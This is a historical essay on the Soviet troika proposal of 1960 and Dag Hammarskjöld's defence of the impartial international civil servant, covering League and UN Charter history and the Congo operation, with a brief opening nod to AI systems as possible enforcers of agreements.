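# The Soviet troika proposal of 1960 and the question of whether an international official, or a machine, can be impartial

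## The Secretary-General's office and the divided world of 1960

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that a three-person executive replace the Secretary-General, the official who heads the UN's permanent staff. One member would come from the Western states, one from the socialist states and one from the neutral states. The plan is called the troika proposal, after the Russian sleigh or carriage drawn by three horses abreast. Khrushchev argued that no one person could be impartial among the three groups. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swede who was then Secretary-General, replied that an official with loyalties of his own can still act impartially. The UN never adopted the plan. Khrushchev's argument also applies to anyone rival states might trust to carry out an agreement between them, and lately to AI systems that might verify or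 enforce such agreements instead of an official.

Khrushchev's three groups roughly matched world politics at the time. The United States and its allies faced the Soviet Union and its allies in the Cold War, and a growing number of countries, many of them former colonies, had joined neither side. Seventeen states entered the UN in 1960 alone, sixteen of them African. One was the Republic of the Congo, which Belgium had ruled until 30 June. The UN's military operation there, whose fairness is still disputed, turned the Soviet government against Hammarskjöld.

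### The League and the idea of an international staff

The office that Khrushchev wanted to abolish goes back to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1919. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, provided for a Secretary-General and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, but left open whom they were to serve.

Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British Cabinet, drew up the first detailed plan for the League's secretariat in March 1919. According to *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020), he would have given each state on the League's Council its own section, staffed by people on loan from that state's foreign ministry and led by a Principal Secretary who dealt with the government at home. The Secretary-General would have served the nine Principal Secretaries. The plan looks much like the troika with nine members instead of three,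 except that Hankey kept a single official in the middle.

Hankey turned down the job of running the Secretariat. Sir Eric Drummond, a Foreign Office official, took it, and on 31 May 1919 he submitted a different kind of plan. He divided the staff by subject (law, economics, treaties and so on), so that officials would work on a problem and not for a country. He later said that a Secretariat of national delegations would have been "nothing more and nothing less than a permanent conference". Drummond still reserved the legal section for a Dutchman and the economic one for an Englishman, on an organisation chart that Moraes reproduces. The powers shared out the posts, but the officials who held them were not supposed to take orders from home.

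In 1919 the negotiators also had to decide how grand the top official should be. They first wanted a "Chancellor", a statesman of world standing, and approached the Greek prime minister and the president of Czechoslovakia, but both declined. They settled for a civil servant with a humbler title. Drummond joked that they had decided they "didn't want an International Dictator".

Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, gave the principle its classic wording in a report that the Council adopted in 1920. In it, he wrote that members of the Secretariat, once appointed, were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens". An official who answers only to an international organisation and takes no instructions from any government is called an international civil servant. Drummond wrote the rule into the League's staff regulations in 1922, and from 1932 every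 new official signed an oath to the same effect, according to Gram-Skjoldager's *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*.

Drummond also brought the British idea of a non-political civil service. During the nineteenth century Britain had replaced patronage with permanent officials who served whichever party was in power and carried out the political choices ministers made. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave at Oxford while under Soviet attack, Hammarskjöld (1961) pointed out that this arrangement depends on there always being a higher political authority able to decide. A British official who meets a hard political question can refer it to a minister. Drummond kept to the British pattern at Geneva. He never addressed the League's Assembly, and though he privately carried messages between quarrelling governments, he took no action that either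 side in a dispute found objectionable.

Gram-Skjoldager describes how German and Italian officials in the League of Nations Secretariat, from the late 1920s on, took directions from their own foreign ministries and leaked information to Berlin and Rome. The officials' oath did not bind the governments giving the orders, a gap the founders of the UN tried to close.

### The Charter, Articles 97 to 101

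Fifty states negotiated the UN's founding treaty, the Charter, at San Francisco in the spring of 1945. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly. The much smaller Security Council is responsible for peace and security and has five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. *Chapter XV* of the Charter sets out the rules for the Secretariat in five short articles.

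Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and the Secretary-General is the organisation's "chief administrative officer". Drummond could have worked under that article in the same way he ran the League of Nations Secretariat.

Article 98 changes the Secretary-General's job by adding a clause that the Covenant did not have. Besides attending meetings and writing an annual report, he must perform "such other functions" as the Assembly, the Security Council and two other councils entrust to him. These functions need not be administrative. The Security Council can make a political decision and ask him to carry it out, even when that involves soldiers.

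Article 99 gave the Secretary-General the power to bring before the Security Council, on his own initiative, any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace. Hammarskjöld noted that legal scholars infer from this a right to make inquiries and conduct quiet diplomacy, since nobody can form such an opinion without finding out what is going on. The idea of this power came from the United States, which had considered giving the UN both a President and a Secretary-General before merging the two jobs.

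Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The member states' promise reflects the lesson of the German and Italian officials. The article matters far more in the UN than its equivalent did in the League because of the two articles before it. An official who commanded troops on the Security Council's behalf while taking orders from one government would in effect be that government's general. The Soviet Union was one of the four governments that proposed the text.

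Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to rules set by the Assembly. Efficiency, competence and integrity come first, with "due regard" for recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible. Hammarskjöld insisted that this had never meant giving each ideology a share of the posts. But by Gram-Skjoldager's figures, Americans held half of all Secretariat posts in 1946 and still a quarter in 1961, so the Soviet complaint had some basis, whether or not the proposed remedy was right.

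### Choosing a Secretary-General

The Security Council's recommendation under Article 97 follows a unanimity rule, meaning that all five permanent members must agree and any one of them can veto a candidate. Some delegations at San Francisco wanted to leave the Council out of electing the Secretary-General, but the conference refused because it held that an official with political duties needed the great powers' confidence.

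The Charter required the permanent members' agreement only when a Secretary-General was appointed. After that, he was meant to be safe from pressure by any single state, and the delegates rejected a three-year term because such a short term might make him anxious to please. Hammarskjöld therefore took office in 1953 with Soviet consent, which Moscow had no power under the Charter to withdraw later. Khrushchev's plan would have changed this by permanently placing a representative of each group of states inside the office.

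The five permanent members still have the last word, although candidates now publish vision statements and take part in webcast dialogues under the procedure set out in the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. By early December 2026 the Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. The leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had the support of eleven of the fifteen members in the tenth poll, as ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports. Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, and either could block her in a formal vote. As Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, the Charter has no provision for what happens if the Council fails to agree.

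At the San Francisco conference, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China also proposed a form of shared leadership, in which the Secretary-General would have five deputies. The Assembly would elect them, like the Secretary-General, for three years on the Security Council's recommendation. Lord Woolton explained the plan for the British government in a parliamentary debate on 14 June 1945 (Hansard, 1945). He said that each deputy could run one main branch of the organisation, and that rotation would stop a few countries from keeping the senior posts to themselves.

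Drummond, by then Earl of Perth and a member of the House of Lords, was appalled. He asked to whom these deputies would answer if the Secretary-General neither chose nor appointed them. People with three years in the job, he argued, would look to their own governments for the next one. He recalled that the Axis Powers had once tried to weaken the League's Secretariat by putting it under "a college of five", with the Secretary-General merely first among equals. By the day of the debate, the responsible committee at San Francisco had already voted down the proposal for deputies, and the conference left them out of the Charter. According to Hammarskjöld, the opponents reasoned much as Drummond did, that deputies would be responsible to the bodies that elected them and not to their chief.

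The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all backed a mild version of divided leadership in 1945, fifteen years before the troika proposal. But the deputies proposed then would have worked under a single Secretary-General, and the proposed text gave them no power to block him.

### Impartiality, personal neutrality and discretion

Much of the quarrel of 1960 was over the meaning of "neutral", which people used for both impartiality and personal neutrality. A decision is impartial if it follows common rules without favouring any party, whereas personal neutrality means that the person deciding has no sympathies or loyalties in the dispute. A referee who has supported one of the teams since childhood is not personally neutral, but may still award every penalty correctly.

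Courts routinely rely on this distinction. Judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, solemnly declare that they will exercise their powers "impartially and conscientiously", and they may not sit in a case in which they earlier acted as counsel. Corell (2020) quotes both rules in *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*. The rules govern what judges do and which roles they may combine, and neither requires judges to have no opinions.

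Outsiders can see only an official's decisions. They can check a decision if the rules allow just one correct answer, but if the rules allow several, a private sympathy could tip the choice and nobody could prove it, perhaps not even the official.

That room for choice is discretion, which is whatever an official's mandate, the instruction given by a political body, leaves open. An order to move a battalion from one named town to another by Friday leaves little discretion. With an order to restore calm in a province, two honest officials could do opposite things and both claim to have obeyed. British civil servants had some discretion too, but statutes, precedents and ministers kept it narrow. The Secretary-General's mandates were often vague because rival states could agree on wording when they could not agree on what should happen, a problem with no British parallel. Hammarskjöld described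 such mandates as "expressing the bare minimum of agreement attainable". If he went back to ask what the words meant, the states would still disagree, and the Security Council might have no majority for any answer.

### The mandate of 13 July 1960

The Congo's army mutinied within days of independence. Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and the rich southern province of Katanga declared its secession. The Congo's president and prime minister cabled the UN for military help. Hammarskjöld used Article 99 to convene the Security Council, which met through the night of 13–14 July.

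The resolution called on Belgium to withdraw its troops but set no date. It also authorised Hammarskjöld to give "the Government" of the Congo whatever military help it needed, and required him to consult that government about the steps he took. The help was to last until the country's own security forces could, in that government's opinion, "meet fully their tasks". This authorisation was the basic mandate for what became the UN's largest military operation up to that time. The United Nations' *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)* records eight votes for the resolution and none against, with China, France and Britain abstaining. Hammarskjöld's Oxford lecture calls the resolution unanimous, which is true only in the sense that nobody voted against it.

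The paragraph did not specify how many soldiers to send, which countries should supply them, when they could shoot or whether they should enter Katanga. Hammarskjöld had filled some of these gaps before the vote by telling the Council that he would follow the principles of an earlier UN force in Egypt. The troops would fire only in self-defence and take no part in internal conflicts. He would ask African states for units first and accept none from the Council's permanent members.

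Other gaps in the mandate appeared within weeks. In early August Katanga's leader threatened armed resistance, and Hammarskjöld called off the UN's entry because he had no authority to enter by force. The Soviet delegate, reading the same resolutions, answered that UN troops had both the right and the duty to remove armed resistance by any means. Then in September the president and the prime minister each declared the other dismissed. Under the mandate, Hammarskjöld had to consult "the Government", but rival claimants to that title now each had supporters among the member states. He had to choose how to treat them, and even doing nothing would have helped whichever side was stronger inside the country.

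### Chronology, June 1960 to November 1961

- **30 June 1960:** The Congo becomes independent of Belgium.
- **10 July:** Belgian troops intervene after the Congolese army mutinies.
- **11 July:** Katanga declares its secession.
- **13–14 July:** The Security Council authorises military assistance to the Congolese government.
- **8–9 August:** The Security Council declares that UN troops must enter Katanga.
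- **5 September:** President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba declare each other dismissed.
- **14 September:** Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the army's chief of staff, takes power.
- **23 September:** Khrushchev proposes the troika to the General Assembly.
- **3 October:** Khrushchev calls on Hammarskjöld to resign, and Hammarskjöld refuses.
- **17 January 1961:** Lumumba's captors kill him in Katanga.
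- **14 February:** The Soviet government announces that it no longer recognises Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General.
- **21 February:** The Security Council authorises force, as a last resort, to prevent civil war in the Congo.
- **30 May:** Hammarskjöld lectures at Oxford on the international civil servant.
- **18 September:** Hammarskjöld dies in an air crash near Ndola, in what is now Zambia.
- **3 November:** The General Assembly appoints U Thant of Burma as acting Secretary-General.

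## The Soviet case: no one man can be impartial, so three should share the office

Khrushchev proposed the troika late in a long speech on 23 September that dealt mostly with colonialism and disarmament. Khrushchev (1960), in *Speech by Mr. Khrushchev, Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, complained that the Western countries got a Secretary-General to their liking, that the staff was lopsided too, and that the Congo had made the results obvious. He answered his critics on 3 October in a second speech, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). That speech is shorter and ruder, and contains most of his reasoning.

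### Why three people

Khrushchev said that between meetings of the Assembly and the Security Council, the Secretary-General alone interprets and carries out their decisions. The Soviet Union had learned in the Congo how much that could matter. It voted on 14 July to authorise the operation and then hated what Hammarskjöld did with it. A permanent member can veto a resolution before it passes, but changing the instructions afterwards takes a new resolution, which the Western members could block. Khrushchev did not spell this out, but it is probably the best reason for a state that already has a veto to care who holds an administrative post.

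Khrushchev denied that anyone could do the job fairly. He told the Assembly that there had never been "any saints on earth" and that one man could not keep in mind the interests of capitalist, socialist and neutral countries at once. He argued that replacing Hammarskjöld with someone worthier would not help, because no Secretary-General could be "the impartial representative of three different groups of states".

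The phrase "impartial representative" is odd, because a representative acts for someone in particular and an impartial official does not. Khrushchev pictured the Secretary-General as weighing the interests of states against each other, and in that case each group does want a representative taking part. If the Secretary-General's job is to apply rules that every member has accepted, the need for representation is much less obvious. The first description fits better when the rules leave more to his judgment, as they did in the Congo.

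Khrushchev argued that looking harder for a good man would not help, because good men disagree about what is good. Everyone has "his own idea of conscience", he said, and the capitalist world, the communist world and the neutral countries each have their own code of ethics. This argument is stronger than the one about saints because it applies even to an honest official. Suppose two politicians both claim to be prime minister and the UN holds the radio station. An official who puts public order first might close it to both of them, while one who puts the elected parliament first might hand it to whichever man parliament supports. Either official could be following his conscience, and his decision would still hurt one of the politicians. But officials need to rely on conscience only where their instructions don't settle the matter, so the argument gets weaker as the mandate gets more precise.

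Khrushchev made a clever concession in the speech. He said a socialist Secretary-General would naturally reflect the most progressive ideas of mankind, but the Western powers would have no faith in him, "and that would be understandable". By the same reasoning, the West could not expect the Soviet Union to believe that Hammarskjöld was impartial. It is hard to imagine the United States in 1960 letting a Bulgarian diplomat command an army in Africa on vague instructions, however spotless his record.

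The comparison is a little unfair, because Bulgaria was a Soviet ally and Sweden was not an American one. In his September speech, Khrushchev had listed Sweden among the "neutral capitalist States" with which the socialist countries got on well, but he still counted the Swedish Hammarskjöld as a representative of the Western powers.

Khrushchev therefore proposed the troika, which he called a "definite guarantee" that the executive would never work to the detriment of any group. It could guarantee this only if each of the three members could block the other two.

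Khrushchev knew that people would say such a body could never decide anything, and he gave two answers. One was that its members' task would be to find wise decisions that suited everybody, which assumes that they could agree. His better answer was that one-sided decisions were useless, since the Western powers were no longer strong enough to impose them. On this view, an executive that could act without Soviet consent would only produce decisions that the Soviet Union would ignore.

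Khrushchev's claim that one-sided decisions have no effect conflicts with his own complaint that the UN did exactly what the colonial powers wanted in the Congo, over Soviet objections. Such decisions do have effects, at least where no great power is prepared to fight, and those are the places where the UN sends troops.

King Hussein of Jordan spoke next and unintentionally showed another difficulty with the proposal. Jordan belonged to no Western military alliance, but Hussein said that there could be no neutrality between communism and freedom and sided with the "free world". He accused the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria and a leading neutral state, of inciting Jordanians to overthrow his government, and came close to blaming it for the bomb that had killed his prime minister that summer. It is unclear which of Khrushchev's three secretaries Jordan could have trusted.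 If one man cannot be fair to three groups of states, it is hard to see how one man could be fair to both Jordan and the United Arab Republic. Followed consistently, the argument leads to one secretary per country, which would turn the office into a conference.

### Who would command the army

The Soviet case is strongest where both speeches connect the Secretariat to disarmament. The Soviet and Western disarmament plans of the time both provided that, once states had disarmed, the UN would have armed forces to use as the Security Council decided. With national armies gone, even a modest UN force would be the most powerful in the world.

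On 3 October Khrushchev asked, in substance, who would command the international force. If the Secretary-General did, he argued, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience. He said there could be no disarmament unless all three groups had guarantees against misuse of the force. On 23 September he had already cited the Congo as a warning of what an international army might do.

Khrushchev was blunter in private when he met Gamal Abdel Nasser, president of the United Arab Republic, on 24 September. In a Soviet interpreter's record of the meeting, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he calls command of the force "a question of questions". He says that the Americans might want to send international troops to the Soviet Union, and that he would rather live under the threat of missiles.

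Nasser's experience with UN troops in Egypt supported him better than anything in the speeches. The troops had been stationed there since the Suez war of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked the country. The UN command once refused to let Egyptian aircraft use an airfield in Sinai, on Egypt's own territory, but gave way when Egypt sent a battalion there. Nasser said much the same happened when Egypt wanted to send a governor to Gaza. Lumumba had no battalion he could use to put similar pressure on the UN command.

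A state with an army can tolerate an official it thinks is biased, because it can refuse to obey him. After general disarmament no state would have an army, so each would need to be much surer of the official before it disarmed. Governments outside the Congo might accept a small chance that the commander there was hostile, but a superpower deciding whether to scrap its missiles might not. Khrushchev could make this argument without showing that Hammarskjöld was biased.

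### The office or the man

The day after the proposal, Khrushchev also told Nasser that he opposed a system and was not speaking out against Hammarskjöld personally "at all". He said Hammarskjöld was far from the worst possible candidate, and that the Soviet government would not object if the Western states wanted him as their member of the three. Nine days later, Khrushchev told the Assembly that Hammarskjöld had always been prejudiced against the socialist countries and should resign.

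Khrushchev was rude about Hammarskjöld in private too. In the same conversation, he called him an obedient tool of the United States and the deputy of its Secretary of State, Christian Herter. He could still consider Hammarskjöld suitable as the open representative of the West, because if any Secretary-General ends up as an American instrument, Hammarskjöld's character hardly matters.

Nasser agreed that the UN was working against Lumumba, but he explained it differently. He said that a Secretary-General's actions depend on the authority the Security Council gives him and on the people who carry out the decisions. Nasser's own soldiers in the Congo had refused to fire on Congolese troops when the UN command ordered them to seize the airfield at Leopoldville, the capital. If Nasser was right, a tighter mandate or a different staff might have solved the problem while keeping a single Secretary-General.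 Khrushchev praised the soldiers and went back to denouncing Hammarskjöld.

Five months later the complaint had become personal. Lumumba was dead, and on 18 February 1961 Khrushchev (1961), in *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, dictated to the Communist Party's Central Committee what a letter to Asian and African governments should contain. "This Hammarskjold killed Lumumba," he said, reasoning that the murderer is the person who allows a killing, not the one who holds the knife. He also said Hammarskjöld had known, when he sent the UN troops, how they would behave. He gave no evidence for this, and immediately took part of it back by blaming the people whose will Hammarskjöld carried out.

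In the dictation, Khrushchev still blamed the system. He said that under the existing structure any office-holder, Hammarskjöld or someone else, would be a stooge of the colonial powers, and only the tactics would vary. But the accusation of murder conflicts with this argument. If Hammarskjöld knowingly betrayed Lumumba, he could have chosen not to, and a better man might have chosen differently. That would be a case for replacing him and keeping the office. Khrushchev ended by ordering a diplomatic text, without insults, so that nobody would have grounds to refuse it.

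### "No neutral men"

The best-known version of the Soviet argument comes from an interview Khrushchev gave the American columnist Walter Lippmann at Sochi on 10 April 1961, not from either speech. Khrushchev was pessimistic about a treaty to ban nuclear tests, partly because the West wanted a single neutral administrator to run the inspections. He told Lippmann that while there are neutral countries, "there are no neutral men".

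Only that remark is Khrushchev's, as reported by Lippmann, who added the interpretation. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in New Zealand's *The Press*, quotes Lippmann as saying that international co-operation would now require a Soviet veto "in the administration as well as in the policy-making". Hammarskjöld, who places the interview in Moscow, quotes another conclusion from Lippmann's article. According to it, the Soviet government now held that no civil servant could be impartial in so divided a world and that the "political celibacy" of the British official was a fiction at the international level. Hammarskjöld left open whether Lippmann had summed up the Soviet view correctly.

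The difference matters because the remark, taken literally, means only that no person is neutral. It does not follow that nobody can make an impartial decision, still less that the Soviet Union should have a veto. Lippmann added both conclusions in his gloss, though they match what Khrushchev had said in October, when he denied that any Secretary-General could be impartial and asked for a guarantee against harmful decisions.

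Khrushchev could hold that there are no neutral men and still propose a seat for the neutral countries. He wanted the third member to look after those countries' interests, as the other two would look after their own sides' interests, and not to act as an umpire between them.

### Bias, distrust and power

Khrushchev moved quickly between three claims: that officials are biased, that states cannot trust even a fair official, and that power inside the office should match power in the world. Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

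Whether Hammarskjöld was biased is a question of fact. To prove that he was, Khrushchev would have had to show that Hammarskjöld's decisions repeatedly favoured one side where the mandate left him a choice, and that nothing in the mandate or the local situation explained the pattern. Khrushchev offered the Congo, a single case, though a large one. Having too many Americans on the staff makes bias more likely, but it doesn't show that any decisions were biased.

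Khrushchev's other evidence was that the Western countries defended Hammarskjöld so vigorously. He asked whether it was not clear whose "saint" Hammarskjöld was. Some of that support was a response to Khrushchev's attack. Time's *National Affairs* reported that the September speech so angered Herter that he went to Hammarskjöld's office and handed him a cheque for $5 million, an advance on the American share of the Congo costs. The cheque is some evidence of dependence, because a UN operation that relies on American advances has a reason to keep Washington happy, but it is not evidence that Hammarskjöld had earned it by doing favours. Skidelsky (2005), in *Dag Hammarskjold’s Assumptions and the Future of the UN*, points out that Hammarskjöld's broad view of his own discretion also brought him into conflict with the United States and France. Hammarskjöld would presumably have had less trouble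 with them if he had reliably served Western interests.

The claim about distrust is the hardest of the three to refute, because people can distrust an official who has never made a biased decision. Khrushchev conceded that the West would not trust a socialist Secretary-General, even though he said such a man would be fair. Distrust justifies the troika only if outsiders cannot tell a fair decision from a slanted one, a mistake could be disastrous, and no milder safeguard would do. The disarmament example supports the second condition well, and the clash of ethical codes partly supports the first. Khrushchev did not discuss milder safeguards, such as narrower mandates, a right to appeal to the Security Council or an easier way to dismiss a Secretary-General.

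Resting the case on distrust raises a further problem. A government can say it distrusts an official whenever it likes, and nobody can prove that it secretly trusts him. If saying so were enough, any state could claim a veto by announcing a suspicion. So the distrust has to be reasonable, and arguing about whether it is soon leads back to how the official has behaved.

The claim about power concerns states more than officials. In the October speech Khrushchev counted more than a billion people in the socialist countries and more than a billion in the neutral ones, out of three billion in the world. He added that the Soviet Union was now at least as strong as the United States. He said an organisation built for the world of 1945 could not function if it disregarded these changes.

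Even if every figure is right, the figures do not justify three equal seats. Military strength would justify two, for the superpowers, and none for the neutral states. Population fits three better, but well over half of the billion people in the socialist countries lived in the People's Republic of China, whose government had no seat in the UN. By number of member states, the socialist group was by far the smallest. Khrushchev also had to explain why an office that carries out decisions should reflect the balance of power when he already had a veto in the Security Council, which makes them. The best explanation is the one about the Congo, that carrying out a vague decision means making new ones. That argument rests on the official's discretion, so it would hold just as well if the Soviet Union were weak.

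### Grievance and tactics

Many people at the time thought the reasoning was a cover. Roberts reported in *Russia's Motives At the UN*, an Associated Press analysis, that the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, and the American politician Henry Cabot Lodge both said the three-man plan would destroy the UN. Hussein called it one of several "slightly concealed efforts" to destroy the organization, along with Khrushchev's suggestion of moving the headquarters out of New York. In 1961 *Time* described the troika as a device to guarantee the Russians a veto at every step, and said Soviet delegates were by then demanding one at every international conference.

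The same Time article has the best evidence that the Soviets had a real grievance. Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna that the troika was a basic, non-negotiable position, and frankly attributed it to how Hammarskjöld had manoeuvred the Soviets out of the Congo. At the test-ban talks, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that "we are never again going to be caught with a neutral".

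The historian Sergey Radchenko contributed the Nasser record and the February dictation, both from Russian archives, to the Wilson Center's collection. They show Khrushchev making the same case in private as in public. This is only weak evidence that he didn't invent it for the Assembly, because he was trying to persuade Nasser in the first and the governments that would receive his letter in the second.

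The Wilson Center Digital Archive's record of the Nasser meeting also gives reasons to suspect Khrushchev's motives. He boasted that during the Suez crisis his government had proposed joint action to the United States in order to expose it, knowing it would refuse. He was therefore quite capable of making an offer in order to have it refused. He also told Nasser that the Americans had lost their obedient majority in the UN, and that Asian, African and socialist countries now made up the majority. Yet within the same fortnight, on 3 October, he told the Assembly that a group led by the United States was dominating it, and he can hardly have believed both claims.

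A wish for equal standing with the United States explains more of this than sabotage or a theory about civil servants. Khrushchev returned to the subject in July 1961 with John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he complains that the Americans had signed a peace treaty with Japan over Soviet protests because they had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. "We wanted to enjoy the same rights," he says, and now both countries had the bomb. Lippmann came away from Sochi with a similar impression. The Harvard Crimson's *Laos* quotes him as writing that Khrushchev "thinks more like Richelieu and Metternich than like Woodrow Wilson", that is, more like the old masters of the balance of power than like the American president who championed the League.

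The troika could be both a sincere grievance and a tactic. If Khrushchev sincerely believed that an international official serves whoever controls him, it made sense for him to want a share of that control, and a veto was the surest way to get it. His persistence suggests that this explanation is more likely than a propaganda stunt. According to Time, few neutral governments liked the troika, but Khrushchev was still insisting on it nine months later. If he had meant only to win them over, he would have had good reason to drop the proposal once they rejected it.

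## Hammarskjöld's case: an official with loyalties can still act impartially

Hammarskjöld answered Khrushchev in the General Assembly on 26 September and 3 October 1960, and then at length at Oxford the following May. He mostly defended the office of Secretary-General in his Assembly replies. At Oxford he took up the harder question of whether anyone can hold that office impartially.

### The man and the institution

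On 26 September Hammarskjöld listed the resolutions that the Security Council and the Assembly had passed on the Congo. "It is your operation, gentlemen," he told the delegates, as Spijkers recounts in *Hammarskjold's grave and legacy*. He meant that he was carrying out what they had voted for, so anyone who disliked the operation should object to those who had voted for it. This only partly answered the Soviet Union's complaints, because the resolutions left open most of the matters it was complaining about.

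He also said the quarrel was about an institution, not a man. In a passage quoted by the American law professor Eric Stein in *Mr. Hammarskjold, the Charter Law and the Future Role* (1962), he would rather see the office "break on strict adherence" to independence, impartiality and objectivity than "drift on the basis of compromise". Hammarskjöld did not explain why, but if a Secretary-General once changes a decision because a great power is angry, every government learns that it can change decisions by getting angry.

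A week later Khrushchev told him to resign. Hammarskjöld was furious and asked to speak at once. According to Spijkers, Frederick Boland, the Irish president of the Assembly, suggested that he go home, calm down, write a reply and let other people read it first. Hammarskjöld spoke that afternoon.

Hammarskjöld first argued that a Secretary-General should leave if he weakens the executive and stay if the executive needs him to survive (UN General Assembly, *883rd Plenary Meeting*, 1960). Although the Soviet government's refusal to work with him seemed a strong reason to leave, it had also made clear that it would not elect a successor and would insist on the troika, which he believed could never be an effective executive. If he resigned, he said, he would "throw the Organization to the winds".

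Khrushchev had undercut his own demand that Hammarskjöld resign. The usual reason to resign over lost confidence is that someone else could do the job with everyone's support, but Khrushchev had just told the Assembly that nobody could.

Hammarskjöld then said it was not the Soviet Union or the other big powers who needed the UN for their protection: "It is all the others." He said he would remain for his term in the interest of those other nations, as long as they wished. Most of the Assembly stood and applauded for several minutes, while Khrushchev and his advisers stayed in their seats, grinning and pounding the table.

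This was an odd thing for an impartial official to say, because he had to serve all the members and had just told them that the UN was "first of all" the organisation of the smaller ones. A Soviet delegate could fairly have concluded that he was speaking as a politician who represented those states. A kinder reading is that rules matter most to states too weak to protect themselves, so an official who upholds the rules helps those states most without favouring them. In the same way, a court that enforces contracts helps people who couldn't collect their debts by force, but it isn't biased towards them. Even so, Hammarskjöld was letting his stay in office depend on the wishes of some members more than others.

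He also said, "The man does not count; the institution does." His admirers thought the man did count. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Mr. Secretary General* (1960) called the office "really his" and said a lesser man would have hesitated to send troops to the Congo. Eleanor Roosevelt predicted in a newspaper column of 7 October (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960) that the UN would act with complete impartiality "as long as the Secretary General is Dr. Hammarskjold". After his death The Spectator (1961) wrote that in a real sense he "was the UN".

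If these writers were right, Hammarskjöld's defence had a serious problem. He needed to show that any honest and competent person could be trusted with the office, because the next Secretary-General might have no exceptional qualities beyond those.

### The Oxford lecture

Hammarskjöld gave the lecture on 30 May 1961, after the university had awarded him an honorary doctorate. His legal adviser, Oscar Schachter, worked on the text with him. Hammarskjöld did not read out the 44 footnotes, but he considered them essential and insisted that the printed edition include them all, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Dag Hammarskjöld's 1961 Oxford lecture*. They cite resolutions, meeting records and legal writings, so that a reader who doubted his account of his powers could check the sources.

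Schachter recalled in 1983 that the Soviet charges of bias had deeply affected Hammarskjöld, who took them as an attack on his personal integrity. That may explain why his lecture, which is largely about law, ends by discussing conscience.

Hammarskjöld began with Khrushchev's reported remark that there are no neutral men, and observed that non-communists held similar views. He took the matter seriously because, if no official could be neutral, the experiment with international staffs had rested on a mistake and the world was back where it had been in 1919.

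He then distinguished two demands for neutrality. Some critics wanted officials never to take a stand on a political question, which was roughly how the League's staff had worked. Hammarskjöld replied that these critics were objecting to the Charter, which allows the Security Council and the Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks. He fully accepted the demand of other critics, who wanted officials who might take a stand, but without being influenced by any national interest, group interest or ideology.

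Hammarskjöld thereby conceded that an impartial Secretary-General will sometimes help one side. If UN troops reopen a road that only one army needs, they have helped that army. On his account, that alone does not make the order to reopen the road partial, because partiality depends on why the Secretary-General gave the order.

Hammarskjöld next considered whether a Secretary-General whose mandate turns out to be controversial could refuse to go on until the members agree on what they meant. He admitted that this was tempting, because it would spare him criticism. But he held that a resolution stays in force until the body that passed it decides otherwise, and that an official has no right to suspend it because some members dislike the results. He said that almost any choice about which countries' troops to send to the Congo would have gone against some member's views, and asked whether he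 should have abandoned the operation for that reason.

This is a good argument against the troika as well as against a timid Secretary-General. If he had to stop whenever a member objected, a state that lost a vote could still get its way by objecting, and every member could veto the execution of UN decisions without a seat in the executive.

Hammarskjöld's legal point was that the political bodies could always instruct him to discontinue an operation, but in practice a single Western veto could block such an instruction in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had faced this difficulty since July. The Council now usually gives peacekeeping missions a fixed term, so a mission ends unless the members renew it. Hammarskjöld did not suggest fixed terms at Oxford, though they would have met part of the Soviet complaint and left him in sole charge between renewals.

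### Narrowing the choices

Hammarskjöld then addressed what he called the crucial issue, whether a Secretary-General can settle controversial questions on a truly international basis when the members have not settled them. He said yes, based on his own experience. He denied being a "delphic oracle" who alone speaks for the world, and described several things that limit the use of personal judgment.

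The first was the Charter, whose principles he thought were general but still specific enough to matter in concrete cases. He gave no worked example in the lecture, only a footnote citing UN documents on Egypt and the Congo. Schachter (1962), in *Dag Hammarskjold and the Relation of Law to Politics*, reprints that footnote to illustrate the same claim. But the Charter's principles can conflict. It protects the territorial integrity of states and also refers to the self-determination of peoples, so supporters and opponents of Katanga's secession could each quote the part that supported their position. Hammarskjöld also read the Charter's purposes broadly and found authority in them for steps that no article mentioned, so the Charter could enlarge his discretion as well as limit it.

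Legal precedent is probably the better restraint. An official who treats one state differently from how he treated an earlier one has to explain why, and Hammarskjöld reminded officials that their own actions set precedents. Before the Congo vote, for example, he announced that he would follow the principles of the earlier force in Egypt, when he did not yet know which Congolese politician those principles would help.

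Hammarskjöld consulted governments on questions that law could not settle. He often talked privately with member states' permanent missions to the UN, which are much like embassies. He also had advisory committees for the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, made up of closely involved governments with differing political positions. He said these committees gave him much of the guidance he needed. He reported to the Security Council and the General Assembly as fully as circumstances allowed, and asked them for instructions whenever he had a chance of getting any.

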